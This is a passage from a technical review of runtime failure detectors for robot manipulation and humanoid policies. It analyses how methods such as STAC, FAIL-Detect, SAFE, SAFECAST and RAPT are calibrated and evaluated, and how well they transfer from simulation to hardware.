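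This detector resembles a runtime monitor that runs only once, at the start. The test shows that it can predict how often a policy will fail under a given condition, but not whether it can identify which rollouts will fail. It could flag 35% of ordinary images and exactly match a 35% failure rate even if every flagged rollout succeeded.

Evaluators can still use the forecasts to choose a mixture of damaging and harmless changes, but they also need to choose some conditions independently. If they select the conditions with an image-distance detector and then test a similar monitor on them, they may leave out the cases that this type of monitor handles badly. The method cannot forecast the effect of a heavier object, because the change is invisible, and it ignores anything that happens after the first image. Its lighting edits also leave the old shadows in place, and the same added object can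 have a different shape in each camera's view.

#### From edited images to generated rollouts

*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), a follow-up from Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics team, uses a video model to generate what the robot's cameras would show as the policy acts in the edited scene, rather than only the first image. The team then rebuilt the edited scenes physically, as closely as they could, and ran the policies there. The whole study used more than 1,600 physical trials.

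For the strongest policy, the video model predicted that unfamiliar target objects would reduce performance the most, followed by coloured cloths in the background, and that small and large soft toys would reduce it the least. The physical trials largely confirmed this order, but the predicted success rates were too low. An evaluator could therefore use the predictions to choose which scenes to build, but not to estimate how many rollouts would be needed to collect 20 failures.

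The videos also showed how the policy would fail. When told to put an unfamiliar pink brush in a bowl, it reached for a familiar banana instead. A robot can make this mistake smoothly and confidently, so a monitor that checks for erratic plans might miss it.

### Sentinel's chair test

*Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) describes an early hardware test of a monitor under staged changes, in which a mobile robot pushed a chair under a table. The monitor, Sentinel, combines the plan-disagreement score and the vision-language model that Agia's later dissertation also describes.

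The plan-disagreement detector is called STAC, short for statistical measures of temporal action consistency. Comparing just two plans can be misleading, because a policy may know two good ways round an obstacle and choose between them at random. STAC therefore samples many plans at each planning step, 256 in the chair task, and measures how much their overall distribution has changed since the previous step. It adds each result to a running total:

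total at step t = D₁ + D₂ + … + Dₜ

where each D is the distance between one set of plans and the next. An alarm sounds when the total exceeds a threshold, set at the 95th percentile of the final totals from successful rollouts.

A running total can reveal slight jitter that persists for a long time, but it also grows with the length of the rollout. Suppose successful rollouts end after 150 steps with a total of 30, and the threshold is 40. A robot that gets stuck would cross the threshold at step 200 even if its plans disagreed no more than usual. When Xu and colleagues reran STAC on a simulated task of putting a nut on a peg, successful rollouts took 151 steps on average, but the mean alarm time was 352 steps. The mean alarm time fell to 119 steps when they used a threshold that rose over time.

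Agia and colleagues staged unfamiliar conditions by changing the size or position of objects. They gave the policies three-dimensional point clouds instead of colour images, partly because a 5% change in an object's size may barely show in an image. This made the staged changes easier for the policies to detect, but it also means the test provides little evidence about changes in lighting or colour.

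Calibration used 50 successful rollouts for each simulated task and 10 for the physical task. The next table compares the chair test with simulated box closing.

| Detector | Failures caught, simulated | False alarms, simulated | Failures caught, physical | False alarms, physical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAC | 93% | 4% | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Vision-language model | 77% | 9% | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
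| Both | 100% | 13% | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

The STAC row uses the same distance measure in both settings. Agia and colleagues used a different measure for the combined simulated result. With that measure, STAC alone caught 99% of failures and raised false alarms on 6% of successes.

STAC's lower detection rate on the chair could be due to chance. The exact 95% confidence interval for 8 detections in 10 failures is 44% to 97%, which includes the simulated result. Sentinel detected every failure, but the interval for its detection rate starts at 69%, and its false alarm rate could be as high as 45%. STAC's results also changed when Agia and colleagues shortened the policy's plans from 16 steps to 8. It then caught all ten failures but raised two false alarms.

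The vision-language model did better on the robot than in simulation. Agia and colleagues suggest that real images are closer to the model's training data than simulated ones. The tasks may also explain the difference, because a chair that has swung sideways is easy to recognise. A monitor's score in simulation is therefore not always an upper limit on its score on hardware.

In a calibration step relevant to FAIL-Detect's results, Agia and colleagues removed successful rollouts with unacceptable behaviour, such as jitter, so that the monitor would not treat that behaviour as normal. This makes sense for a robot that has to work gently. But if testers later label every completed task a success, an alarm on a jittery success counts as false, even though the calibration was meant to produce it.

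### How FAIL-Detect scores an observation

Xu and colleagues' system, FAIL-Detect, learns only from successful examples. They tried several scores within it, and logpZO did best. They compared the scores with STAC only in simulation because STAC was too slow for the hardware tests.

An observation O is a list of numbers combining image features with the robot's own state. It has 4,176 numbers in the towel task. Calculating logpZO takes three steps:

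1. Pair observations from successful demonstrations with random noise Z of the same length, drawn from a standard normal distribution. Mix each pair in different proportions, O[s] = O + s(Z − O), with s between 0 and 1. Train a neural network f to predict the direction from the observation to the noise, so that f(O[s], s) ≈ Z − O.
2. At runtime, use the network to turn the current observation into an estimate of noise in a single step: Ẑ = O + f(O, 0).
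3. Add up the squares of the numbers in Ẑ. This sum, ‖Ẑ‖², is the score.

The name comes from the logarithm of the probability of the noise estimate. For standard normal noise, that logarithm equals a constant minus half of ‖Ẑ‖², so a high score means an improbable estimate.

For a toy observation of (3, −1), the network might output (−2.9, 1.2), which gives a noise estimate of (0.1, 0.2) and a score of 0.05. For an unfamiliar observation of (5, 4), it might output (−3, −2), which gives an estimate of (2, 2) and a score of 8.

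Xu and colleagues explain the score by saying that familiar observations should produce something close to a random noise sample. The single-step shortcut works a little differently if the training pairs are random, as they usually are in this kind of model. When s is 0, the network receives the observation with no trace of the noise paired with it, so its best prediction is the average of Z − O, which is −O because the noise averages zero. A well-trained network should therefore turn familiar observations into something close to zero.

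The score then measures how far the network's output is from that simple answer. Networks often make larger errors on inputs unlike their training data, so the score can work as a monitor, but it isn't guaranteed to. Xu and colleagues found that their learned scores sometimes relied more on simple information, such as whether the gripper was open, than on the images.

#### Letting the threshold vary over time

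FAIL-Detect calculates its time-varying threshold in four steps:

1. Divide the successful calibration rollouts into two groups.
2. At each moment, average the scores in the first group.
3. For each rollout in the second group, find the largest amount by which its score rises above that average at any moment.
4. Choose a margin large enough to cover 95% of those largest rises, and add it to the average at every moment.

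Suppose the average score is 10 while the robot approaches the towel and 30 while it grasps the towel. With a margin of 12, the thresholds are 22 and 42. A score of 35 would raise an alarm during the approach but not during the grasp. A constant threshold of 42 would miss the unusual approach. In some tests, Xu and colleagues also widened the margin at moments when the scores of successful rollouts varied more.

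### Why 76% and 74% are hard to compare

FAIL-Detect's best balanced accuracy averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on hardware. The two averages come from very different tests, so the small gap between them doesn't establish that almost all of its reliability carried over.

The simulated robots put a nut on a peg, passed a hammer between two arms, moved a can and assembled a frame for hanging a tool. To create unfamiliar conditions, Xu and colleagues raised a camera by 10 cm partway through the rollout, as if someone had bumped it. The physical robot handled cloth, and the changes were the pulled towel, the crumpled towel with the spatula, and the green towel. No task or change was used in both settings, so a harder change could have offset an easier task when the two sets of results were compared.

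Both averages also use whichever score did best in each condition. A robot's operator has to choose one score in advance, and picking the best one afterwards inflates the result more when there are few failures. The number of failures differed greatly. In the simulated tool-hanging task with the raised camera, the policy failed in about 940 of 2,000 rollouts. The table gives the numbers for the unfamiliar physical scenes. "Reset" means Xu and colleagues calibrated the threshold on successes from the new scene, and "familiar" means they used successes from the ordinary one. The calibration columns count the successes used to set the margin.

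| Scene and policy | Calibration, reset | Test failures, reset | Calibration, familiar | Test failures, familiar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crumpled towel, flow policy | 13 | 8 of 20 | 23 | 21 of 50 |
| Green towel, diffusion policy | 14 | 11 of 20 | 12 | 24 of 50 |
| Green towel, flow policy | 14 | 2 of 20 | 18 | 12 of 50 |

When a test has two failures, missing one changes balanced accuracy by 25 percentage points. Even with 8 failures and 12 successes, a balanced accuracy of 74% has a standard error of about 10 points. The standard error for the simulated tool-hanging test would be about 1 point. The hardware result is therefore compatible with either no loss of reliability or a substantial loss.

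On hardware, the logpZO score ranked among the top three in 9 of 12 comparisons and first in 7. But the 12 comparisons apply two accuracy measures to the same six combinations of scene and threshold, so they provide less evidence than 12 independent comparisons would.

A newer hardware test fixes the number of failures in advance. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) uses 19 successful rollouts for calibration, the minimum for a 5% false alarm rate. Each physical task then has 20 more successes and ten failures of each type. Using equal numbers keeps good detection of a common failure type from masking poor detection of a rare one, although each miss lowers the detection rate for its type by 10 percentage points. The study scores recordings and counts a detection only if the score is above the threshold at or after the annotated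 start of the failure, so an alarm that stops before then does not count.

### A threshold from one scene fails in another

The most important result from FAIL-Detect's hardware tests is that most scores did worse when Xu and colleagues set the threshold in the familiar scene and used it in an unfamiliar one. In some cases, the monitor flagged nearly every rollout, including the successful ones. In simulation, by contrast, thresholds set with the camera in its normal position still worked after the camera moved.

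With the crumpled towel, 29 of the 50 test rollouts succeeded and 21 failed. A monitor that flags all 50 has a balanced accuracy of 50%. It may have detected that the scene is new, but its flags don't help predict whether the robot can handle it.

Bad luck with a small calibration set cannot explain this. If the threshold is the highest score from 12 successful runs, and later successes come from the same distribution, the chance that more than half of them score above it is 0.5¹², or about 0.02%. The scores must have shifted with the scene. Xu and colleagues suggest that their physical policies were more sensitive to the staged changes than the simulated policies were to the raised camera. The changes themselves could equally explain the difference, since crumpling a towel alters the task and not just the view.

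Scores can also shift in ordinary use. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) lists operator behaviour, hardware wear and sensor drift among the reasons a conformal guarantee may not strictly hold after calibration.

#### The cost of resetting the threshold

To correct for the changed scene, Xu and colleagues recalibrated the monitor with successful rollouts from the new scene. For the crumpled towel, they used 17 successes, four to compute the average and 13 to set the margin. At a 58% success rate, collecting 17 successes takes about 29 rollouts on average, and the robot fails in about 12 of them with no calibrated monitor to catch the failures.

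Someone also has to know that the scene has changed. This is realistic in a laundry that switches from white towels to green ones on a known date. In a home, the next unfamiliar scene could be anything, so the operator would have no successes from it in advance. Where the change is predictable, improving the policy may be a better use of the time. Majumdar and colleagues collected about 100 extra demonstrations under each of three conditions that hurt performance and retrained one of their policies, which then succeeded two to seven times as often in those conditions. The monitor would also need recalibrating for the new policy.

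#### Were the false alarms really false?

Xu and colleagues reply that many of the flagged successes were poor ones. The robot often moved slowly or jerkily in unfamiliar scenes before completing the task, and they suggest that such rollouts should perhaps count as failures. They have a point, since an operator may well want to know that a robot is yanking a towel around. Agia and colleagues excluded jittery successes from calibration for a similar reason.

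However, the published labels count these rollouts as successes. Reclassifying them because they scored badly would make the monitor right by definition. A fair test would need a written standard for acceptable movement, applied by someone who had not seen the scores.

Relabeling poor successes as failures would not improve the balanced accuracy of a monitor that flags everything. Suppose 20 of the 29 crumpled-towel successes were bad enough to count as failures. The monitor would then catch 41 of 41 failures but raise false alarms on all nine remaining successes, so its balanced accuracy would still be 50%. To be useful, it must not flag at least some of the good rollouts in the new scene. One way to attempt this without calibrating again is to add a second check. *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning Via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (2026) uses a vision-language model to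 examine each anomaly and discard those that do not threaten the task.

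## Detectors trained across many tasks or moved from simulation to hardware

Some detectors learn from failed rollouts as well as successful ones, and failures on a physical robot are slow and sometimes risky to collect. Reusing a detector on tasks it has never seen, or training it in a simulator and then moving it to the robot, would save a lot of work. Three parts of a detector could carry over: the features it takes as input (such as activations inside the policy), the weights that turn those features into a score, and the alarm threshold. Researchers have carried over different combinations of these parts, with very different results.

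### One detector for many tasks

*SAFE* trains one detector on several tasks and tests it on others. VLAs' success rates drop from 80–90% on familiar tasks to 30–60% on new ones, and nobody can collect failures for every new instruction in advance.

At each planning step, the detector reads the VLA's last hidden layer, just before the policy produces a movement. A version called SAFE-MLP passes this list of numbers, e, through a small network g, and a function σ squashes the result to between 0 and 1. The score is a running total:

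s_t = σ(g(e₁)) + σ(g(e₂)) + … + σ(g(e_t))

Training pushes the score, a running total of the outputs, towards its maximum, the step number t, in failed rollouts and towards 0 in successful ones. If the outputs over three steps are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, the totals are 0.1, 0.3 and 1.2. For a successful rollout, the training penalty is the sum of those totals, 1.6. For a failed one, it is the sum of their shortfalls from 1, 2 and 3, which is 4.4. Another version, SAFE-LSTM, replaces the running total with a recurrent network, which carries information from step to step. Either version trains in about a minute and adds less than a millisecond per step.

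This training treats every step of a failed rollout as a failure. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* points out that many of those steps are normal. For example, a robot may grasp a carrot properly and fail only when putting it in the bowl. The paper instead trains its detector to make the highest score in a failed rollout exceed the highest score in a successful one. *ReAP* (2026) replaces the constant failure label with a target that changes linearly over the rollout. If annotators have marked when each failure began, training can also leave out everything after that moment, so the detector learns what precedes a failure.

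The next table gives SAFE-MLP's ROC-AUC on new rollouts of the training tasks and on tasks held out of training. π0-FAST is a variant of π0 that generates movements as a sequence of discrete codes.

| Policy | Setting | Familiar tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | LIBERO simulator | 0.727 | 0.735 |
| π0-FAST | LIBERO simulator | 0.901 | 0.804 |
| π0 | LIBERO simulator | 0.735 | 0.733 |
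| π0 (a reproduction) | SIMPLER simulator | 0.895 | 0.848 |
| Average of the four | Simulation | 0.814 | 0.780 |
| π0-FAST | Physical Franka arm | 0.868 | 0.642 |

The physical set has 30 successes and 30 failures for each of its 13 tasks, three of which were new to the detector in each run. No other detector scored above 0.642 on the new tasks.

The main problem seems to be new tasks rather than the physical robot, because on familiar tasks the detector did better on the arm than it did on average in simulation. Moving to new tasks lowered its score by 23 points on the arm, compared with 10 for π0-FAST in LIBERO and 3 for the simulated average. If the scores of failures and successes follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold with a 10% false alarm rate would catch about 62% of failures on familiar physical tasks and 22% on new ones.

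#### Why new physical tasks were harder

*SAFE* attributes the result to the variety of physical failures. Its evidence comes from t-SNE, which plots feature vectors as points in two dimensions and tries to keep similar vectors close together. For π0-FAST in LIBERO, features from failed rollouts of different tasks gather in one region, a "failure zone". Most of those failures look alike because the arm becomes unstable and moves out of the camera's view. The plot for the physical arm shows no such region.

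The map alone is weak evidence, because features that overlap in two dimensions may be easy to separate in thousands of dimensions. The detector did separate these features on familiar physical tasks. OpenVLA's failures in LIBERO also don't form a single region, yet the detector scored as well on new LIBERO tasks as on familiar ones.

A simplified plan-disagreement score that compares one plan per step provides better support. On new tasks with π0-FAST, its ROC-AUC was 0.81 in LIBERO but 0.38 on the arm, so failing physical rollouts usually had more consistent plans than successful ones. That would make sense if the simulated policy typically failed by moving erratically and the physical one by freezing or by continuing smoothly after dropping an object. *SAFE* includes a frozen policy and a slipped object among its physical examples, but doesn't report how often each kind of failure occurred.

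There are several other possible explanations:

- The two π0-FAST policies have different weights. One was trained further on LIBERO and the other on DROID, a large collection of physical robot demonstrations.
- The LIBERO tasks were new to the detector but probably not to the policy, which had been trained on that benchmark. On the arm, the policy had no extra training for the 13 tasks, so its features may have been less orderly.
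- LIBERO's tasks share a style of scene and instruction, whereas closing a door has little in common with unfolding a cloth.
- With three held-out tasks per run, the choice of tasks matters. The plan-disagreement score learns nothing from the training tasks, but it still fell from 0.45 on the arm's familiar tasks to 0.38 on its new ones.

A shortage of training data is a less likely cause, because the ten familiar physical tasks provided 600 rollouts for training and validation, compared with 350 from the seven familiar LIBERO tasks.

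Detectors can also do worse on new tasks in simulation. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* tested a detector that measures distance to stored examples, using OpenVLA in LIBERO, and its balanced accuracy fell from 76% on familiar tasks to 64% on new ones. In the corresponding test in *SAFE*, a similar detector's ROC-AUC rose slightly, from 0.67 to 0.69. The metrics differ, but the opposite directions suggest that the effect of new tasks varies a lot even with the same policy and simulator. To isolate the effect of hardware, someone would have to rebuild the 13 physical tasks in simulation and run the same policy in both settings.

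#### What equal numbers of successes and failures hide

Collecting equal numbers of successes and failures hides how often the policy normally fails, and therefore what share of alarms would be correct in routine use. Thirty failures might come from 60 attempts at a hard task or from 600 at an easy one.

Having equal numbers of successes and failures in each task also removes a shortcut available in simulation. In SIMPLER, the policy succeeded in 77% of attempts to move one object near another, 50% of attempts to open a drawer and 80% of attempts to close one. A detector that only recognised the task, and used that task's failure rate as its score, would have a ROC-AUC of 0.66 without monitoring the attempt itself. On the physical set, where every task has a 50% failure rate, the same detector would have a ROC-AUC of 0.5.

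This could explain part of the gap between LIBERO and the arm. It would also be consistent with the alarms that *SAFE*'s detector raised after a single step in LIBERO, since a task's difficulty is visible before the robot moves. It can't explain the good result on new tasks in SIMPLER, where each robot had only one new task and recognising that task would not help.

Knowing a task's difficulty helps more in deciding whether to start a robot than in deciding when to stop it, so in this respect the balanced physical set tests a runtime monitor more strictly than the simulated sets do.

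#### Thresholds on new tasks

A detector's alarm threshold must also work on new tasks, which ROC-AUC does not measure. *SAFE* calibrates the threshold on successful rollouts of familiar tasks and then applies it to new tasks, a use the conformal guarantee does not cover. The false alarm rate stayed close to the chosen rate in two of the five settings and exceeded it in the other three, two simulated and one physical.

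A stricter calibration method helps but doesn't solve the problem. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) looks for a threshold that meets two targets with high confidence: a maximum false alarm rate and a minimum share of failures caught before they begin. Calibration requires failed rollouts with annotated failure times, and sometimes no threshold meets both targets. When one did, the false alarm target held on new tasks in 40–86% of runs, depending on the setting, compared with 0–21% for the baseline detectors. The study covered 228 simulated tasks and 8 physical ones.

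### The same detector under stronger changes

*SAFECAST* retests the *SAFE* detector on another Franka arm, with new objects and tasks, clutter, and different lighting and starting positions. It also tests contrast sets as a remedy. To build one, experimenters make small changes to a familiar task, such as adding a soft toy or rewording "pick up the cube" as "grab the cube", and run the policy again. They then add the resulting rollouts to the detector's training data, its calibration data or both.

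One policy was π0, which never succeeded in preliminary tests and needed extra training on 20 demonstrations. The other was π0-FAST, without further training. The table lists the physical rollouts available for each detector, as successes / failures.

| Policy | Use | Familiar conditions | Contrast set |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | Training | 17 / 27 | 6 / 26 |
| π0 | Calibration | 14 / 28 | 9 / 21 |
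| π0-FAST | Training | 25 / 22 | 13 / 18 |
| π0-FAST | Calibration | 19 / 19 | 12 / 20 |

That makes 148 rollouts per policy before testing, 62 of them from the contrast set for π0 and 63 for π0-FAST.

#### Why always predicting failure scores well

*SAFECAST* measures F1 at nine target false alarm rates, from 10% to 90%, and averages the results. For π0, the original detector scored 0.41 and the version with contrast sets scored 0.54, both below the 0.73 from predicting failure every time. For π0-FAST, predicting failure every time scored 0.77, which was higher than the original detector's 0.75 but lower than the 0.81 from the version with contrast sets.

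A monitor that always predicts failure misses nothing, so its recall is 1, and its precision equals the share of rollouts that fail, p. Its F1 is therefore

F1 = 2p / (1 + p)

The published scores imply that about 58% of the π0 test rollouts and 62% of the π0-FAST ones failed. With failures that common, most indiscriminate alarms are correct. F1 does not count successful rollouts that a monitor correctly leaves unflagged, and this monitor flags every successful rollout.

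A useful monitor can have a lower F1 than one that always raises an alarm. Suppose 58 of 100 rollouts fail, and a monitor catches 29 of the failures with 4 false alarms. Its F1 is 0.64, compared with 0.73 for constant alarms, but its balanced accuracy is 70%, compared with 50%.

A detector that flags rollouts at random makes a fairer comparison. If it flagged a share a of rollouts, its F1 would be 2pa / (p + a). The next table adds this F1 to the published results, assuming that the random detector flags exactly the target share.

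| Target false alarm rate | *SAFE*, π0 | *SAFECAST*, π0 | Random, π0 | *SAFE*, π0-FAST | *SAFECAST*, π0-FAST | Random, π0-FAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.17 |
| 20% | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.30 | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.30 |
| 50% | 0.43 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.55 |
| 90% | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Average of all nine | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.51 |

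On π0, the original detector did no better than random flagging. At a 10% target false alarm rate, its F1 of 0.17 means it caught only about a tenth of the failures. Contrast sets roughly doubled that share. The averages understate this gain because they include settings nobody would choose, such as interrupting 90% of good rollouts. On π0-FAST, both detectors did much better than random at every practical setting, although their actual false alarm rates may have exceeded the targets.

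The original detector's F1 on π0 rollouts was much lower on the robot than in simulation, but the comparison can't separate the effect of hardware from that of having a tenth of the training data. F1 averaged 0.71 in simulation, where only 36% of rollouts failed. It was 0.41 on the robot, even though a higher share of rollouts failed there, which would normally raise F1. The simulated detector had learned from 452 rollouts under familiar conditions and the physical one from 44, and the policies had also been trained differently.

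#### Two different areas called ROC-AUC

*SAFECAST* also reports a ROC-AUC of 0.26 for the original detector on π0 and 0.38 with contrast sets. Both values are on a different scale from the usual one. On the usual scale, they would be worse than guessing, and reversing the scores would give a good detector.

*SAFE* takes the highest score from each rollout and considers every possible threshold, so its ROC curve covers false alarm rates from 0 to 100%. *SAFECAST* measures detection and false alarm rates only at its chosen calibration settings and sums the area under that part of the curve. If those settings covered false alarm rates from 0 to 60%, a perfect detector would score 0.60 and a random one 0.18. If they reached 90%, the scores would be 0.90 and about 0.41. A detector that always raises an alarm scores 0 on this measure because it produces a single point with no area under it, whereas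 its ordinary ROC-AUC is 0.5.

In one experiment, adding contrast sets only to calibration, with the detector's weights unchanged, raised the reported figure from 0.26 to 0.34 on π0 and from 0.55 to 0.66 on π0-FAST. The version of ROC-AUC in *SAFE* would not have changed, because it does not use the calibrated threshold. Some of the reported gain may therefore come from the new thresholds covering a wider range of false alarm rates, rather than from scores that better separate failures from successes.

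The improvements were highly consistent over 30 random seeds, although new seeds are no substitute for new trials on the robot.

Adding more kinds of variation does not always help a detector handle new ones. In simulation, *SAFECAST* tried coloured tabletops, dim and tinted lighting, passive sentences and double negatives. Combining all of them generally worked less well than using the original distractor objects and paraphrases.

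### Training in simulation and calibrating on the robot

*SAFECAST* directly tests moving a detector from simulation to hardware. It trains a detector on simulated π0 rollouts, sets the threshold with contrast-set rollouts from the physical arm, and tests it on that arm. The comparison detector uses physical rollouts for both training and setting the threshold.

| Detector's training data | Threshold data | Average F1 | Area under the partial curve |
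|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | Physical | 0.478 | 0.228 |
| Simulated | Physical | 0.523 | 0.410 |

The simulation-trained detector did better on both measures. Its 0.523 is not directly comparable to the 0.54 reported earlier for contrast sets on π0, which seems to average fewer settings. The published contrast-set results average exactly 0.478 over all 15 settings tested, including targets as low as 2%, so the physical detector here is probably the same contrast-set detector.

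This suggests that some of what a detector learns from simulated rollouts can still apply on a physical robot. That wasn't obvious, because the versions of π0 used in simulation and on the robot were trained differently, which could have changed what their internal features represent.

For π0, the simulation-trained detector's advantage may come from having seen many more successes. Its training set, including the contrast set, has 539 rollouts, of which 31 are failures, while the physical set has 76, of which 53 are failures. The comparison therefore doesn't show that simulated rollouts are as good as physical ones. A test with equal numbers would show whether each simulated rollout is less useful for training, and training on both sets together might beat either one alone.

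The threshold was still set with data from the robot, so the test provides no evidence that a detector trained and calibrated entirely in simulation would work on hardware. Both detectors also scored below 0.73, the score from always predicting failure, and the partial-curve areas have the same weakness as before.

#### A humanoid monitor that learns normal movement

Munn, Tidd and colleagues (2026) report a stronger hardware result in *RAPT*, a monitor they built for a Unitree G1 humanoid. The robot's policies learned in simulation to walk, throw and perform two dances. RAPT learns what normal movement looks like from many simulated runs and needs no examples of failure.

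A recurrent network reads the robot's body sensors, such as its joint positions, 50 times a second. For each sensor reading o it produces an expected value μ and a variance σ², which says how much that reading normally varies. The deviation score for the reading is

ℓ = ½ [ ln(2πσ²) + (o − μ)² / σ² ]

If a reading is 0.3 above its expected value and normally varies by 0.1, the part of the score that depends on the error is 4.5. If the reading normally varies by 0.5, that part is 0.18. The monitor can therefore react strongly to a small error in a steady joint and tolerate a larger one in a joint that always moves irregularly.

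To set the threshold, Munn and colleagues recorded three normal one-minute runs on the physical robot. An alarm sounds if any reading's score exceeds its calibration maximum by more than five standard deviations. A similar rule with a smaller margin applies to the average over all readings. An optional range check also raises an alarm when a reading leaves its normal limits. In simulation, monitoring the worst reading worked better than monitoring only the average, because a fault often affects just a few sensors.

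Calibrating the monitor on the real robot accounts for constant differences between simulation and hardware, such as extra sensor noise or motor delay. Without calibration, the monitor would flag these differences as anomalies, which can be useful for debugging. During integration, RAPT revealed that the wrist controllers were set too weakly.

The physical test had 15 normal runs and 63 in which the experimenters introduced a problem, such as a push, an added load, a motor failure or sensor readings in the wrong order.

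| Monitor | Anomalous runs flagged | Normal runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| RAPT with range check | 56 of 63 | 1 of 15 |
| RAPT alone | 54 of 63 | 1 of 15 |
| LSTM-VAE, an older recurrent monitor | 18 of 63 | 2 of 15 |
| Isolation Forest | 16 of 63 | 2 of 15 |
| Deep SVDD | 18 of 63 | 9 of 15 |

The combined monitor's 89% has an exact 95% interval of about 78% to 95%, so chance does not explain its lead over the alternatives. Its false alarm rate is much less certain, because one alarm in 15 runs is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.2% to 32%. In simulation, Munn and colleagues set the thresholds to interrupt 0.5% of normal runs. Confirming a rate that low on the robot would take about 600 runs without an alarm.

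Run length also affects the chance of a false alarm. The normal test runs lasted between one and ten minutes, and the false alarm came in a deliberately difficult ten-minute run. At 50 readings a second, the monitor had 30,000 chances to raise an alarm in that run, ten times as many as in a one-minute run. Half of the longer runs took place the day after calibration, which is a modest check that the threshold still works later but gives little evidence about the effect of months of wear.

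At 0.5% false alarms, the combined monitor flagged 72% of anomalous runs in simulation, compared with 89% on the robot. The difference doesn't mean the monitor works better on hardware, because the simulated test covered 15 categories of fault and four tasks, while the physical test included only problems the experimenters could safely create. The physical test also used a different rule to set the threshold.

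The choice of physical problems affects the result. In an earlier version of the study, with 24 anomalous and 3 normal runs, the combined monitor flagged 18 of the 24 anomalous runs (75%). The simple range check alone caught 15, and the learned model caught 16. The larger test has no separate result for the range check, so it's hard to tell how many of the 56 detections needed a model trained in simulation.

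RAPT's task also differs from that of a VLA failure detector. Each run's label recorded whether someone had introduced a problem, not whether the robot failed, so an alarm on a load that the robot carried without trouble counts as correct.

### Which parts carried over

*Diagnosing and Recovering from Observation-Space Shift at Long-Horizon Skill Seams* (Wagh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a less successful move to hardware. The simulated robot performs three household skills in a row. The monitor estimates from camera images how far the current skill has progressed and raises an alarm when progress stalls. Its ROC-AUC was 0.90 in simulation.

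In 45 trials on a physical Franka arm, the monitor's ROC-AUC was 0.63 for new trials with familiar objects and 0.67 for unfamiliar ones. It caught half the failures and raised false alarms on 26% of successes. Wagh and colleagues conclude that the results are too uncertain to distinguish from chance. They also report a near-perfect score on hardware, but reject it because the monitor was trained on rollouts of the same objects used to score it.

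Probably only the monitor's design and general-purpose image network carried over from simulation, although they describe the monitor as unchanged. They held out one trial or one group of objects at a time, which only makes sense if they refitted part of the monitor to the physical recordings. The alarm rule also differed, since on the arm it checked whether progress had reached a fixed level by a deadline.

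The next table compares the physical tests by where each part came from.

| Test | Features | Detector weights | Threshold | Result on the robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SAFE*, new tasks | VLA's internal activations | Other physical tasks | Other physical tasks | ROC-AUC 0.64, false alarms above target |
| *SAFECAST*, trained in simulation | VLA's internal activations | Simulation | Physical contrast set | F1 0.52, against 0.48 with physical training |
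| Munn and colleagues | Body sensors | Simulation | Three normal physical runs | 56 of 63 anomalies, 1 false alarm in 15 |
| Wagh and colleagues | Outside camera | Probably refitted on the robot | New rule for the robot | ROC-AUC 0.63 to 0.67 |

Weights trained in simulation carried over best for the humanoid, and one likely reason is its sensors. Simulators represent joint angles and speeds fairly directly, and the policy had learned from those same simulated readings. Camera images, by contrast, depend on lighting, textures and viewpoint, and they may miss the important event. Wagh and colleagues argue that this was a problem for their arm, because its external camera often could not show whether the gripper had lost the object. They had not recorded the gripper's width, which might have shown the loss.

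The humanoid also repeated movements that the monitor had been trained on. In *SAFE*, all the training data for the physical detector came from the same arm, so the detector did not have to transfer from simulation to hardware, but it still lost much of its accuracy on new tasks. Changing the task can evidently reduce accuracy more than moving from simulation to hardware.

Both detectors with weights trained in simulation used thresholds set on the physical robot, and neither study reports how well its detector performs with a threshold set in simulation. Munn and colleagues recorded all the sensor data from their 78 runs, so they could test such a threshold by replaying the recordings, without running the robot again.

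## Telling harmless novelty from changes that cause failure

Some of Xu and colleagues' monitors flagged successful towel folds because the scene was new, even though the robot could handle it. Whether a test exposes this fault depends on which rollouts it contains. Combining the condition with the outcome gives four kinds:

| | The policy succeeds | The policy fails |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar condition | Ordinary success, should stay silent | Ordinary failure, should raise an alarm |
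| Novel condition | Harmless novelty, should stay silent | Novel failure, should raise an alarm |

A novelty detector raises alarms on all novel cases (the bottom row), and a good failure detector raises them on all failures (the right-hand column). Their alarms differ only on ordinary failures and harmless novelty. A test with only ordinary successes and novel failures therefore can't distinguish the two detectors.

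A monitor that could only recognise changed scenes, but did so perfectly, would flag every rollout in a changed scene and none in the usual one.

| Rollouts in the test | Failures caught | Successes flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 familiar successes, 20 novel failures | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 100% |
| Those 40 plus 20 novel successes | 20 of 20 | 20 of 40 | 75% |
| Those 60 plus 10 familiar failures | 20 of 30 | 20 of 40 | 58% |
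| 20 novel successes, 20 novel failures | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 50% |

Adding more familiar successes to the test would hide the problem again. If the test in the second row had 80 of them instead of 20, the false alarm rate would fall from 50% to 20% and balanced accuracy would rise to 90%, but the monitor would still interrupt every success in a changed scene. Evaluators therefore need to report the false alarm rate on novel successes separately.

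### Defining a shift by its effect on performance

*Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning* (Farid, Veer and colleagues, 2021) avoids the problem by redefining OOD. A condition counts as OOD only if the policy's average cost is higher there than under the training conditions. For grasping, a success costs 0 and a failure costs 1, so the average cost is the failure rate. A new lamp that leaves the failure rate unchanged therefore doesn't count as OOD.

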